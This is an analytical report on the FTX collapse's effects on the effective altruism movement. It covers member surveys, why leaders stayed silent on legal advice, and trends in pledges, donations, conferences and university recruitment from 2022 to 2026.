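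Replying to Carey, Moss maintained that the survey suggested "a relatively limited reduction in morale". He accepted that the true effect could be worse if disaffected members had dropped out, but he hadn't seen much evidence of that. EA also seemed to be growing faster than it would if people were leaving in large numbers. He suggested asking members how many people they knew who had left, or surveying former members. Rethink Priorities had discussed a survey of former members with another organization but lacked the staff and money to run it.

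Carey trusted personal impressions more than surveys of selected groups. But personal impressions come from a selected group too, and Carey described the disillusioned people as older, more independent-minded and more academically successful than most. A movement might reasonably worry more about losing such people than about a half-point change in a survey average, but we can't infer from their disillusionment how common the feeling was.

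The typical respondent was no less satisfied than before or had dropped by a single point, so "small" is a defensible description of the change in satisfaction. It understates the damage as a whole, because trust and willingness to be seen with EA fell a great deal, including among many people whose satisfaction had barely changed. Satisfaction can stay fairly high while trust falls because it depends on friends, interesting work and shared ideas as well as on a community's leaders.

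### What came out after the survey closed

Respondents judged EA on what they knew by the end of December 2022. They had heard about the fraud and the lost grants, and many had heard about the purchase of Wytham Abbey, though arguments about it continued into the new year. They had not yet read Bostrom's apology for his old email, learned of Cotton-Barratt's misconduct, or heard allegations that EA leaders had received warnings about Bankman-Fried years earlier. Those allegations were directly relevant to trust in leaders, because in the experiments on charity scandals, trust fell much further when a whole board had known about the wrongdoing and done nothing. Bankman-Fried's trial and the accusations against Nonlinear were still most of a year away.

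When the results came out, one reader expected they would look "significantly worse if done in March rather than Dec". Rethink Priorities had permission to contact about 1,600 respondents again and hoped to do so within two or three months, but it didn't start collecting new answers until 11 December 2023. It now thinks it plausible that satisfaction reached its lowest point between the two surveys.

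## Why leaders stayed silent and what the silence did to trust

By the time members answered the FTX questions in December 2022, the people who knew most about EA's ties to Bankman-Fried had largely stopped discussing them in public. Some stayed quiet for more than a year. Their lawyers had told them to, and most members never heard the reasons in detail.

### From condemnation to caution

Leaders spoke quickly at first. On 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered members' questions on the EA Forum. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had no money tied up in FTX but would pause most new grants to longtermist projects for about a month, and that raising money for good causes could not justify fraud. An hour later, a post appeared with a title calling fraud in the service of EA unacceptable. Its vote score of 712 is the highest of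 any post in the Forum's index on the collapse.

MacAskill had resigned from the Future Fund with Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022). On 11 November he posted a Twitter thread, which he republished the next day as *A personal statement on FTX* (MacAskill, 2022). In it, he judged it more likely than not that FTX's leaders had used customers' deposits to bail out Alameda.

Then Effective Ventures, the legal parent of CEA and 80,000 Hours, began requiring staff and board members to get central approval before commenting publicly on FTX. On 15 November Shakeel Hashim, CEA's head of communications, posted an explanation of why members weren't hearing as much as they would like. Two days later his colleague Julia Wise (2022), in *Media attention on EA (again)*, warned that any public comment about FTX could have legal implications. A commenter on her post raised allegations that several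 CEA board members had known in 2018 that Bankman-Fried was behaving unethically at Alameda.

Former Alameda employees were quiet too. One, commenting anonymously under *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (2022), had never signed a promise not to criticize the company. The commenter assumed former colleagues were worried about the scandal itself.

On 18 November, Karnofsky wrote that he was waiting to discuss FTX because he expected to think more clearly after some weeks or months, and because hasty remarks could feed hostile news stories. By 24 March 2023, he had published enough scattered comments for someone to collect them in *Holden Karnofsky's recent comments on FTX* (2023).

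### How a public statement becomes a legal problem

When a company goes bankrupt, lawyers gather its remaining assets, called the estate, for the people it owes. They can also try to recover money the company paid out earlier, which is known as clawback. Open Philanthropy's managing counsel described the two main kinds of clawback claim on the Forum on 13 November. A preference claim covers payments from the last 90 days before the bankruptcy. A fraudulent conveyance claim reaches back up to two years and covers payments that allegedly moved money out of creditors' reach. The estate's lawyers can bring such a claim even against a charity that did nothing wrong.

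The estate can also pursue people who received the money second-hand, for example through FTX's foundation. These recipients have a defense if they gave something of value in return, in good faith, without knowing that the estate could undo the original payment. In litigation over Bernard Madoff's fraud, an appeals court ruled that the estate only had to show that recipients knew enough that they should have investigated further, not that they had deliberately ignored red flags.

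As a result, the question members most wanted answered was also the most dangerous for leaders to address. If a charity's leader wrote candidly about having heard bad things about Bankman-Fried in 2018, that might have given the estate evidence against the charity, because the law generally treats an organization as knowing what its chief executive knows.

Lawsuits also involve discovery, in which each side can force the other to hand over emails, chats and other documents and to answer questions under oath. Lawyers suing a charity may receive a huge number of documents, and they can use a public post to work out where to look and to help persuade a judge that their demands are reasonable. A lawyer who had worked on cases about Enron and Lehman Brothers warned on the Forum on 21 November that even honest people mix up what they knew at the time with what they later read in the press. One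 careless sentence could make someone appear to have known about the fraud months before they did.

Ordinary members also feared legal discovery. Open Philanthropy's counsel reported in a follow-up, *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022), that people kept asking whether their messages would "end up in court or in Bloomberg" and whether they should delete everything. Deleting documents that must legally be kept can look like a cover-up.

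Privilege protects confidential exchanges between a client and a lawyer from discovery, but a client who shares the advice can lose that protection. Zach Robinson, who became chief executive of the American half of Effective Ventures in January 2023 and later of CEA, explains in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024) that this made leaders hesitate to explain legal advice even to their own staff. British law protects fewer documents than American law, and Americans are quicker to sue, so Effective Ventures feared ending up with Britain's weaker protection and America's greater legal risk.

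The British half also faced a formal inquiry by the Charity Commission for England and Wales, which its chief executive, Howie Lempel, announced on 30 January 2023. Trustees must put their charity's interests first, and those can differ from the EA movement's. Effective Ventures housed around a dozen projects, and if one project's statement led to a lawsuit, all of them would share the cost, including those with nothing to gain from talking about FTX. Anyone who accused a named colleague of ignoring warnings might also have faced a defamation claim, though Robinson's account doesn't mention that risk.

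### MacAskill's seventeen months

In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) explains why he took so long to speak at length. He drafted a post soon after the collapse, but his personal lawyers strongly opposed publishing it, and advisers told him things would be clearer by January. The date kept slipping. By March 2023 he felt comfortable speaking and had a post ready.

But by then, Effective Ventures had hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz objected that a public statement from MacAskill might influence what other witnesses said. As he remembers it, the firm told him that his draft came close to making it consider resigning from the investigation. He was on the charity's British board, but his role at the Future Fund barred him from the board's decisions about FTX. The charity also couldn't share its legal advice with him, so he found it hard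 to judge the risks himself.

His interviews with the podcasters Sam Harris and Spencer Greenberg finally came out in early April 2024, and his written reflections followed on 18 April. He regretted misjudging how long everything would take, and still felt "pretty clueless" about what the right decisions would have been.

Effective Ventures had relaxed its rules long before that. From February 2023, staff needed approval only for comments on its legal structure or its relationship with FTX, the subject members were asking about. Some staff were confused or scared and remained cautious about other topics too. But people in EA did publish reflections in this period, including Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, who posted his on 31 March 2023. Those who had been closest to Bankman-Fried said the least.

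### An investigation that members couldn't read

On 13 December 2023, Robinson announced that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. Halperin (2023), the former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, confirmed this the next day. His team had reviewed tens of thousands of documents and interviewed dozens of witnesses. Robinson put the legal fees for this and related work at more than $750,000. Effective Ventures decided not to publish further details, to protect its legal privilege and people who had spoken in confidence.

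Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from the board over disagreements with its leaders about FTX, called the investigation narrow and said it mainly concerned the charity's legal exposure (Kagan, 2024, *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV*). Kagan wanted an outside investigation of the mistakes EA had made, with public results.

Mintz's published finding is reassuring about leaders' part in the fraud, but it leaves open whether they had heard that Bankman-Fried lied to investors or mistreated colleagues and had promoted him anyway. Leaders who did so would have shown terrible judgment even if they had no part in the fraud.

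Robinson doubts that a second investigation could settle such questions. Witnesses would probably insist on confidentiality, while members would need details before they trusted the findings. That would make a full account very hard to produce, but leaders could still publish a partial one based on their own records and memories.

### What leaders could have said safely

Open Philanthropy's example shows that some useful statements carried little risk. Within a day of the Future Fund team's resignation, grantees knew that Open Philanthropy, the largest remaining funder, was solvent and what it would do next. But Open Philanthropy had apparently taken no FTX money, so it faced less risk of clawbacks. Karnofsky's first post also left out what he or his colleagues had previously heard about Bankman-Fried. Open Philanthropy's example is therefore weak evidence that Effective Ventures could have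 spoken freely about the past.

Effective Ventures could have explained its silence much better. Many members didn't realize that people at seemingly separate organizations all worked for the same legal entity and had to follow the same policy. Robinson agrees that Effective Ventures should have made this clearer. Kagan and Cotton-Barratt had meant to write about the policy but resigned from their boards first. Robinson planned to finish their drafts, then put them aside for more urgent work.

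The policy was probably also stricter than necessary. When Effective Ventures pressed its outside lawyers to explain their advice, it often found the advice too broad, and it kept finding more topics that staff could safely discuss. Robinson thinks leaders should have learned much sooner how legal privilege worked, and spent less time arguing over individual statements.

### Was the caution worth it?

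One prominent Forum user thought the legal danger was greatly exaggerated. If 10% of the leaders who wrote publicly about FTX were drawn into legal proceedings, and each of them spent $10,000 and 25 hours, the expected loss from speaking would be $1,000 and two and a half hours per leader. The user thought most leaders would gladly accept that.

The same user paid someone to examine past cases. In the main Enron trial, prosecutors called 25 witnesses, 23 of them from a list of 31 possible witnesses. The trial's witnesses had worked for Enron or its auditors, or had testified as investigators, experts or volunteers. None resembled the head of a charity that had taken a fraudster's donation.

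But as another commenter pointed out, criminal trials are a poor guide here because an estate recovers money through civil lawsuits and settlements. The Madoff trustee filed about 1,000 civil suits and ran up roughly $1.4 billion in legal fees. FTX's estate sought money from Effective Ventures, and both halves of the charity settled. The $1,000 estimate also leaves out what a statement could cost the speaker's employer or colleagues. It seems far too low for an Effective Ventures board member, though it may be about right for a person with no FTX money and little inside knowledge.

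Members also argued about reputation. In the comments on MacAskill's reflections, someone with 20 years' experience at a multinational company defended the lawyers' advice, arguing that public soul-searching would make EA look like Bankman-Fried's accomplice when it should present itself as one of his victims. Another commenter replied that outsiders had no reason to believe EA's assurances of innocence. Companies that keep quiet after a scandal usually also get rid of everyone who was close to it, guilty or not. EA's leaders had stayed quiet but had neither removed those people nor held a public investigation.

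A leader's silence should have made members more suspicious only if leaders who had ignored warnings were more likely to stay silent than those who hadn't. For example, a member might think there is a 20% chance that a certain leader ignored serious warnings. If 90% of leaders who had ignored warnings would stay silent, but only 25% of the others would, the leader's silence should raise that estimate to 47%. If lawyers would keep 90% of both groups silent, the estimate should stay at 20%. The Enron lawyer was therefore right that members shouldn't infer guilt from silence that lawyers had advised. But many members didn't know how widely the advice applied, and even those who did had no new reason to drop their original suspicion.

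### Signs of lost trust

No study isolates the effect of the silence on trust. Many members had already lost trust in EA's leaders by the December 2022 survey, when the silence had lasted only a few weeks. The following March, *TIME* reported that EA leaders had received repeated warnings about Bankman-Fried. A member who lost trust that spring might have been reacting to this news, the lack of a full reply, or both. The studies of other scandals described earlier didn't compare silence with an apology or an explanation.

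In the most telling testimony, Robinson says he believes the communications policy "contributed to a loss of trust in prominent EA figures and institutions" and seriously hampered members' attempts to understand what had happened. His account is more credible because it reflects badly on organizations he led. He is still unsure whether adopting a strict policy was a mistake, because it may have prevented undeserved lawsuits, though outsiders can't check whether it did.

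People on the EA Forum kept asking for answers long after FTX collapsed. Its index lists a call for an independent investigation on 12 November 2022, the day after the bankruptcy, and another on 24 July 2024. When Robinson wrote in *The Washington Post* in March 2024 that EA had learned from FTX, a commenter on *Recent and upcoming media related to EA* (2024) found the article "quite hollow" and dismissed the Mintz investigation as mostly public relations. A reader of Kagan's post wrote that the wounds might have faded but hadn't healed. These views come from people who cared enough to comment, so they can't show how common such feelings were.

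More detail reassured some people. After Robinson published his long account of the reforms in October 2024, a reader with little connection to Effective Ventures wrote that the specifics gave them confidence that the charity had taken reform seriously. Much of the detail covered financial controls, donor checks and conflicts of interest, and Effective Ventures could probably have published at least some of it earlier.

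Legal risk had also fallen by then. According to *The FTX Bankruptcy Statute of Limitations Has Expired* (2025), the two-year US deadline for clawback suits passed in November 2024, though some recipients abroad could still face claims under local law. Leaders still had other reasons to say little. MacAskill compared discussing FTX to touching an open wound, and many leaders told Robinson that harsh criticism on the Forum made them reluctant to post there. Legal advice was therefore only one possible cause of what Rethink Priorities found when it later surveyed members about a vacuum of leadership in EA.

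## Donations, pledges and participation from 2022 to 2026

EA's leaders said little about FTX, but CEA and other organizations kept publishing figures for how many people read their newsletters, took their courses and gave money. In October 2023, almost a year after FTX went bankrupt, an anonymous EA Forum user gathered these figures and found that most had started falling, or stopped rising, around the time of the bankruptcy.

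### The first year after the bankruptcy

In the table, the EA Newsletter is CEA's monthly email. EA Funds collects donations for a cause and lets specialists choose the grants.

| Measure | Before FTX failed | By August or September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| EA Newsletter subscribers | Rising by 289 a month | Falling by 153 a month |
| New Giving What We Can pledges | Rising | About 70% fewer than in 2022 |
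| Monthly donors to EA Funds | More than a year earlier, every month since 2017 | About 20% fewer than a year earlier |
| Gifts to EA Funds, January to September | Already down on 2021 | 23% less than in 2022 |
| Logged-in Forum users | Up 143% in the year to October 2022 | No change over a year |
| Online course participants | Mostly more than in 2021 | Mostly fewer than in 2022 |
| Views of the website's introduction to EA | Fairly steady for years | Lowest since 2017 |

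The size of the damage varied a lot. The newsletter's shift from growth to decline was striking, but losing 153 subscribers a month shrinks a list of nearly 60,000 by only about 3% a year.

Pledges fell furthest. Giving What We Can later counted 1,520 people whose 10% pledges began in 2022 and 584 whose pledges began in 2023, a fall of 62%. Trial pledges, which run for a limited time, fell from 978 to 481. Pledge numbers had dropped before without any scandal, from 979 in 2016 to 533 in 2019, but the largest one-year fall in that period was 33%. The median age of new pledgers also fell from 28.6 to 26.8, which means pledges fell faster among older people than among students and recent graduates.

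People who had pledged rarely withdrew formally. Only 103 10% pledges ended in 2023 and 2024 combined, while 1,450 people signed new ones. But pledgers who lose interest can stop giving without withdrawing. Giving What We Can's evaluation of 2023 and 2024 found that only about 30% of pledgers were still recording donations five years after they signed, and its surveys gave little reason to think most of the others were giving without recording it.

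That attrition began long before FTX, so it is more useful to compare the same people in successive years. Of the 163 people who pledged between 2009 and 2011 and hadn't withdrawn, 53 recorded a donation in the pledge year that began in 2021, 46 in the next and 45 in the third. This is a small group of unusually early members, but the figures are consistent with a modest loss among veterans and a much larger one among people who might have joined.

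80,000 Hours did better than the rest. Its website visits, podcast listening, new newsletter subscriptions and applications for careers advice all dipped in the first half of 2023. But when a member of its outreach staff shared the figures, the anonymous analyst agreed that they looked much better than everyone else's.

There is less evidence about EA Global, CEA's main conference series. In April 2023 Benjamin Todd wrote that he had heard applications didn't seem affected, and CEA hadn't answered the analyst's request for application numbers. Attendance rose in London and fell in the San Francisco Bay Area, but attendance doesn't show how many people wanted to come, because CEA chooses whom to admit and how large a venue to hire.

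Two of the declines may have started before November 2022. Fewer people visited the introductory web page in June 2022 than in February, before MacAskill's book revived interest. The number of Forum posts with at least two upvotes peaked in August 2022, probably because of a contest for criticism of EA.

### The missing December donors

Many people donate to charity at the end of the year. In 2022, EA Funds had only 6% more donors in December than in November, compared with an average of 36% more over the previous five years.

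If 1,000 people gave in November, about 1,360 would give in December in a normal year, but only 1,060 would at the 2022 rate. That is about 300 fewer donors than expected, or 22%.

Comparing November and December 2022 gives better evidence of an FTX effect than the yearly total does, mainly because the months are adjacent. Bitcoin had been losing value for a year by November 2022, and American inflation had been high since the spring of 2021. If those things were keeping donors away, they should have done so in both months, and the ratio of December to November donors would have been about the same as in 2021. But November 2022 had more donors than November 2021, and December was the first month in EA Funds' history with fewer donors than a year earlier.

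The December comparison also counts people rather than dollars, so a few rich donors can't distort it as they did the yearly total. In September 2023, two of the funds received about $1.3 million, compared with roughly $1.8 million in the previous eight months. Gifts to EA Funds in 2023 were 35% behind 2022 through the end of August, but 23% behind with September included.

The 22% estimate rests on a single December, and the five-year average doesn't show how much the rise usually varies. FTX also went bankrupt on 11 November, so part of the "before" month came after the news. The true effect was larger than 22% if some donors had already stopped giving in November, and smaller if others had rushed to help grantees who had lost their FTX money.

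Some of the missing donors may have distrusted EA Funds. Others may have given directly to a researcher left without funding, waited to learn which projects needed money, or never received the usual appeal. The timing makes it likely that FTX's collapse caused the drop in donors, but not necessarily by reducing trust.

### Crypto, publicity and outreach

Members who owned cryptocurrency had less to give by the time FTX failed, because bitcoin lost about two-thirds of its value between November 2021 and October 2022. Judging by the analyst's percentages, gifts to EA Funds were already about 44% lower in the first nine months of 2022 than in the same months of 2021, an exceptionally good year, which suggests that the loss of wealth mattered. Roughly three-quarters of the fall in dollars between 2021 and 2023 therefore happened before the scandal. The number of donors, though, kept growing until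 FTX failed. Falling wealth can explain smaller gifts, but it doesn't explain the sudden loss of donors in December or how much time people spent on the Forum.

Publicity better explains the web and Forum figures. For years, EA's homepage had received 10,000 to 20,000 views a month. After *What We Owe the Future* came out in August 2022, monthly views rose to about 50,000 in October, then nearly doubled in November because of curiosity about FTX. Almost any later month would look weak compared with those, so the 80,000 Hours staff member saw most of the figures as a return to normal growth.

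The analyst replied that a return to normal would have meant slower growth, whereas the newsletter and EA Funds were shrinking. This is a good answer for those two, which had grown steadily for years before the book. It is weaker for the Forum, because its number of users couldn't have kept more than doubling every year.

Another commenter pointed out that 2023 should have been an excellent year for EA, because the public had suddenly become interested in the dangers of AI. In *Estimating EA growth rates*, Li (2023) projected that Google searches for the existential risk from advanced AI would rise by 269% that year while searches for effective altruism fell by 21%. News about FTX had inflated the 2022 figure for EA, so some fall was inevitable. Still, EA apparently gained little from the surge of interest in AI risk, which it had been warning about for years.

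Perhaps the most serious alternative to distrust as an explanation is that many EA organizations, including CEA, paused or reduced their outreach after FTX. Every newsletter loses some readers each month, so if new ones stop arriving, the list shrinks even if trust hasn't fallen. Giving What We Can may have skipped its usual January pledge drive in 2023, and it didn't make pledge growth its main aim until early 2024.

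80,000 Hours, by contrast, had three full-time outreach staff and paid for advertising. Li projected that its newsletter would grow by 74% in 2023, while the EA Newsletter, which relied on word of mouth and links from CEA's own site and programs, would shrink by 1%. This suggests that outreach matters, but the organizations' names may also explain some of the difference. A student put off by Bankman-Fried's philosophy might still have signed up for careers advice from an organization without "effective altruism" in its name.

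These explanations overlap because FTX was one reason organizations cut back. Nobody has published the data that would help most to tell them apart, such as whether the newsletter was losing more old readers or attracting fewer new ones.

### CEA's more hopeful estimates

In the same month as the pessimistic analysis, CEA's Angelina Li published estimates suggesting that EA was still growing. Li had collected figures from 14 EA and related projects in August 2023 and projected them to the end of the year. Li then sorted them by stage of the engagement funnel and averaged the growth rates, giving more weight to larger and more relevant projects.

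| Stage | Growth in 2022 | Projected growth in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 73% | 30% |
| Middle | 53% | 68% |
| Late | 61% | 8% |

The averages combined very different results. CEA's introductory online course was on track to lose 18% of its participants. The middle-stage average was so high partly because strong applications to the Atlas Fellowship rose 91% and two projects that Li couldn't name grew rapidly. The early stage included readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular in EA but not formally connected to it. Li found that changing the weights made little difference to the results and that the choice of projects mattered more.

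Comparing one calendar year with another also made 2023 look better than it was. Suppose a website has 100 users in January 2022 and gains 10 a month, reaching 210 in December and averaging 155 for the year. If it stays at 210 through 2023, its yearly average rises by 35% even though it has stopped growing. Many EA programs grew quickly in 2022 and then leveled off or shrank slightly, so this could explain much of the apparent growth. The analyst raised the problem at the time, and Li had already warned that the projects' figures mixed running totals with yearly additions.

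The analyst revisited the estimates about eighteen months later and judged them far too optimistic, because conference attendance, course participation, Forum use and the number of EA Funds donors had all kept falling. Li replied that the uncertainty had been wide, that the figures covered more than general EA community building, and that CEA no longer used the method.

Li projected that new pledges to Giving What We Can would fall by 44% in 2023, and the analyst reported a fall of about 70%. The final figure was 62%, closer to the analyst's.

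In July 2023, CEA wrote that growth in the number of newcomers was probably at or above a healthy level. Asked about this after Li's estimates came out, CEA's interim head replied that 30%, taken at face value, was exactly what CEA had historically aimed for, though he thought the target should perhaps be a bit higher. He also didn't want to make major strategic changes while his role was temporary.

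### CEA stops pursuing growth

Zach Robinson's arrival as chief executive didn't change this immediately. According to CEA's strategy for 2025 and 2026, CEA gave growth low priority in 2024 while it hired staff and reorganized. It also cut its spending by $5.9 million, or 24%. Attendance at EA Global and the regional EAGx conferences fell in 2023 and again in 2024. CEA called the declines across its programs "modest" and was encouraged that they weren't worse.

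The 2024 figures are poor evidence of distrust, because an organization that spends a quarter less and isn't trying to grow will probably shrink whatever people think of it. However, CEA's decision can't explain why the newsletter and EA Funds began to decline at the end of 2022, and the decision was also connected to the scandal. Robinson described EA as having been in a "defensive crouch" for more than two years. The anonymous analyst complained that CEA hadn't told members at the time that growth was a low priority, which left them to guess why the numbers were falling.

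Giving What We Can began pursuing new pledges in the same year that CEA stopped pursuing growth. The number of 10% pledges starting in 2024 rose by 35%, to 790, while CEA's programs were still shrinking. Both organizations had been through the same scandal, so pursuing growth evidently made a difference. But Giving What We Can's pledge numbers had been very low the year before, so some of the rise might have happened anyway.

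### The recovery in 2025

In 2025 CEA set out to grow again, tracking how many people were at each stage of the engagement funnel each year. For example, someone who views three or more pages of the EA website counts as exploring, someone who completes a course counts as more deeply involved, and someone who attends EA Global counts as starting to act on EA's principles. CEA counts each person once per stage, however many events they attend, and includes people at later stages in the totals for earlier ones.

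The Centre for Effective Altruism (2026) reported growth of 20–25% at every stage of engagement, against targets of 7.5–10%. The number of people exploring EA rose from about 47,000 to 58,000, the more involved group from 8,000 to 10,000, and the group starting to act from 3,900 to 4,900. CEA also estimated that the number of people from its programs in recognizably high-impact jobs had grown by about 20%, but it had to extrapolate for the last part of the year because of a supplier's data problem in November.

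Some of the growth percentages that CEA published for individual programs don't match its counts. CEA reported 20% growth for EAGx, but attendance rose by 13%. It also reported 233% growth for a university program that went from 36 highly engaged members to 84, a 133% increase. The percentages below come from the counts.

| People counted once a year | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visitors viewing at least three pages | 31,000 | 40,208 | +30% |
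| Newsletter readers clicking at least one link | 12,354 | 14,535 | +18% |
| Logged-in Forum users | 11,318 | 11,419 | +1% |
| Forum users reading 20 posts and writing something | 1,809 | 1,798 | −1% |
| Virtual event attendees | 1,230 | 2,630 | +114% |
| EA Summit attendees | 409 | 1,095 | +168% |
| Online course graduates | 561 | 769 | +37% |
| EAGx attendees | 2,866 | 3,238 | +13% |
| EA Global attendees | 2,294 | 2,943 | +28% |

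EA Global is the most convincing success. CEA's announcement of its 2026 conferences describes the 2025 London event as its largest ever. Attendees have to apply and usually travel, and CEA says it didn't lower its admission standards. Better use of travel grants probably helped. *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025) reports that attendees used about 98% of the travel support CEA approved, up from 70–75% previously.

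The growth in people exploring EA is harder to interpret. Website visitors could account for as many as 9,200 of the 11,000 extra people at that stage. During the year, CEA redesigned the site and moved its board of job and training opportunities there, where it was regularly the most viewed page. Someone browsing for a job could open three pages without becoming more interested in EA. Similarly, attendance at EA Summits, which are smaller introductory conferences, rose partly because CEA supported nine of them instead of three.

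Higher spending wasn't the main reason for the growth. CEA's spending rose by only 0.4%, excluding projects it absorbed during the year. It spent considerably more on marketing and communications, but these still made up just 4% of its costs. CEA credits better focus and outreach, such as more emails to possible conference attendees. This suggests that its earlier lack of effort was a larger part of the problem in 2023 and 2024 than it had seemed, but the growth may also reflect the time that had passed since FTX, and the figures can't separate the two effects.

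The Forum hardly grew. Cheng (2026), in *Moving on from the EA Forum*, considers it an achievement that the decline stopped, given that CEA had cut the staff working on the site from about five to two. While Cheng ran the Forum, even technical changes that had seemed certain to increase its use made surprisingly little difference. Controversy attracted the most activity and produced the worst discussions, which helps explain why the Forum was so busy in the months after FTX collapsed. So a quieter Forum doesn't always mean a less healthy movement.

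### How close EA came to its 2022 level

The newsletter's subscriber count has more than recovered. It passed 60,000 for the first time in mid-2025 and was approaching 64,000 early in 2026. CEA had made the sign-up form more prominent and stopped requiring new subscribers to confirm their address, so the total would have risen somewhat even if interest had stayed the same. Fewer than a quarter of subscribers clicked a link in 2025.

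New lifetime pledges have only partly recovered. Klijnstra (2026), the chief growth officer of Giving What We Can, reports 1,080 new 10% pledges in 2025, almost twice the number in 2023 but 29% below 2022 and 12% below 2021. About 14% of the new pledgers signed up at EA Global or EAGx conferences, so some came from the existing community.

Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* gives a growth rate of 24% for the year, although the 1,080 pledges that started in 2025 are 37% more than the 790 that started in 2024. The two rates probably differ because some people signed late in 2024 and chose to start in January. According to the same evaluation, new trial pledges rose by 43%, which would take them to about 1,100, more than in 2022. People are apparently willing to try giving again, but fewer are making a lifetime commitment than before the collapse.

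CEA hasn't published matching conference figures for 2022, but Li's 2023 projections give a rough upper limit for 2025 attendance relative to 2022. Li projected that attendance would fall by 21% at EA Global and 38% at EAGx. If those projections were about right, and attendance fell further in 2024, EA Global attendance in 2025 was at most back to its 2022 level, and EAGx attendance was at most about 70% of its own 2022 level. Some of the gap reflects the number and size of events CEA chose to hold.

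For 2026, the available figures are mostly targets. CEA aimed for growth of 10–15% at each stage, less than it had just achieved, because it wanted to spend more of the year improving its programs before expanding them. Cheng's team didn't try to enlarge the Forum. Giving What We Can had increased its core staff from 10 to 16, according to *GWWC's 2026 strategy* (2026). It wanted about 1,500 new 10% pledges, almost exactly as many as in 2022.

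Donations have also recovered unevenly. The Animal Welfare Fund, one of the EA Funds, raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. It had a full-time head, while the other funds were operating at a minimal level until CEA could hire people to run them.

*Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) covers more than 70 organizations that raise or direct money for effective charities. It found that about 24 of them moved more than $1 million in 2025, up from 22 the year before. One moved more than $1 billion, which no organization had done before. But roughly 80% of the money went through Coefficient Giving and the charity evaluator GiveWell, so the total depends heavily on a few very rich donors. Giving What We Can's donors and pledgers together record a little over $80 million a year. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving announced a single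 gift of $1 billion to GiveWell.

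## Recruitment at universities

People tend to join university groups early in their involvement with effective altruism, so if the FTX collapse had left these groups with few members, pledges and donations might not have fallen until years later. Losing those members would also have hurt AI safety, which recruited many of its future staff from these groups.

### How the groups recruit

A new EA group usually starts with two or three volunteers and a table at the university's clubs fair. CEA then helped organizers run an introductory talk and an "introductory fellowship", a weekly discussion course. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, Banerjee (2023) describes the course at Columbia University, where he had led the EA group. The course began with effective charities and animal welfare, then covered human extinction, longtermism and AI, and ended by encouraging students to attend a conference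 or retreat.

Three months after getting involved, Banerjee flew to San Francisco for EA Global, where he had about thirty of the short one-to-one meetings that take up much of an EA conference. He then spent several days at a retreat for people who recruit longtermists, and became president of his group soon afterward.

EA funders also paid many student organizers, which is unusual for college clubs. CEA's accelerator program gave new groups a mentor, teaching materials and usually a stipend. It began in 2021 with a pilot of seven groups. By autumn 2022 it had 112 organizers from 63 groups, and 104 of them received stipends, according to CEA's *Retrospective*.

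Almost 700 people finished an introductory fellowship at those 63 groups in 2022, but few became deeply involved. Organizers of the 27 groups that answered a question about this reported 55 to 66 newly committed members that semester. CEA thought organizers tended to overestimate, and very roughly guessed that 15 to 25 students had become committed because their group existed.

### Why the groups mattered to AI safety

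In 2023, CEA said it concentrated on universities partly because students are still choosing careers, have time for new ideas, and make friends who can encourage them to act on those ideas. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative's *Help us launch AI safety university groups* (2026) cites a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which university groups were the most common influence on respondents' careers. Because the survey covered people already working in the field, it can't show how many would have entered it without a university group.

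Some EA groups were running separate AI safety courses before FTX collapsed. In early 2022, the Georgia Tech group ran one for 33 people. About 30 of them had no previous involvement with the group, and around 15 finished the course planning to work in the field. A similar course at Oxford had about 60 participants. One organizer knew of more than 80 EA university groups that year but counted only 16 with substantial AI safety activities. By November, the count had risen to about 30.

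Even before the scandals, some organizers preferred to advertise AI safety groups without the EA label, because computer science students had no reason to guess that a club called "effective altruism" would discuss AI.

### What outsiders had heard about FTX

From November 2022 to February 2023, interviewers working for Rethink Priorities asked students what they thought effective altruism meant and where they had first heard of it. Most had never encountered it. *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?* (West, 2023) reported that of the 233 students who had, only 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. Ben West, then CEA's interim managing director, concluded that overall the collapse hadn't changed attitudes toward EA very much.

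One commenter objected that neither question asked for an opinion. A student who first heard of EA in 2021 could truthfully answer "from a friend" without mentioning that FTX had since put them off. The commenter would have asked students what concerns, if any, they had about EA. The interviews also ended eight months before Bankman-Fried's trial, which put the story back in the news.

Rethink Priorities surveyed the American public before and after FTX's collapse. Few people knew of EA, and about 99% of those who did said nothing about FTX. Their attitudes stayed positive and may have improved. People who knew about both EA and FTX thought much less of EA than the others did, by about 1.5 standard deviations. This estimate is very uncertain, and people who knew about both may have been more critical to begin with.

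In May 2023, CEA asked university organizers how worried they were about their group's reputation on campus. The average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Only two organizers mentioned FTX. Both said they hadn't seen any effects, though one thought this might change in the autumn. These responses exclude any organizers who had already quit because of the scandal.

West pointed out that organizers could easily overestimate the problem from their own experience. If 5.6% of students who have heard of EA bring up FTX, an organizer who talks to 40 of them has about a 90% chance of hearing about it at least once, and will probably remember that conversation better than the others.

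### The few people who did know

The FTX scandal can hurt a university group even if potential recruits have never heard of it, because it can put off people who have, especially organizers. Organizers read far more about EA than other students do, and their names are attached to the group. In the December 2022 survey, 38% of members said they were less likely to associate publicly with EA. If the only student willing to run a course decides not to, thirty others who know nothing about FTX can't take it.

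In 2026, a first-time organizer described two incidents which show that a few critics can disrupt a joint event more easily than recruitment at a clubs fair. About 200 people visited the group's table at a fair, and only one came to attack EA, calling it a way for rich people to feel good while doing harm. Later, another club pulled out of a joint event after its members raised concerns about EA, although the publicity was ready. The organizer suspected that FTX had played a part, but the visitor hadn't mentioned it and the other club hadn't explained its concerns.

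Donors also knew about the scandal, and fundraisers told West that a couple of significant donors had become more cautious about paying for EA movement-building, a few had given more to replace FTX's money, and most had hardly changed. West's best guess was that the scandal had barely hurt fundraising for particular causes but had mildly to moderately hurt community building.

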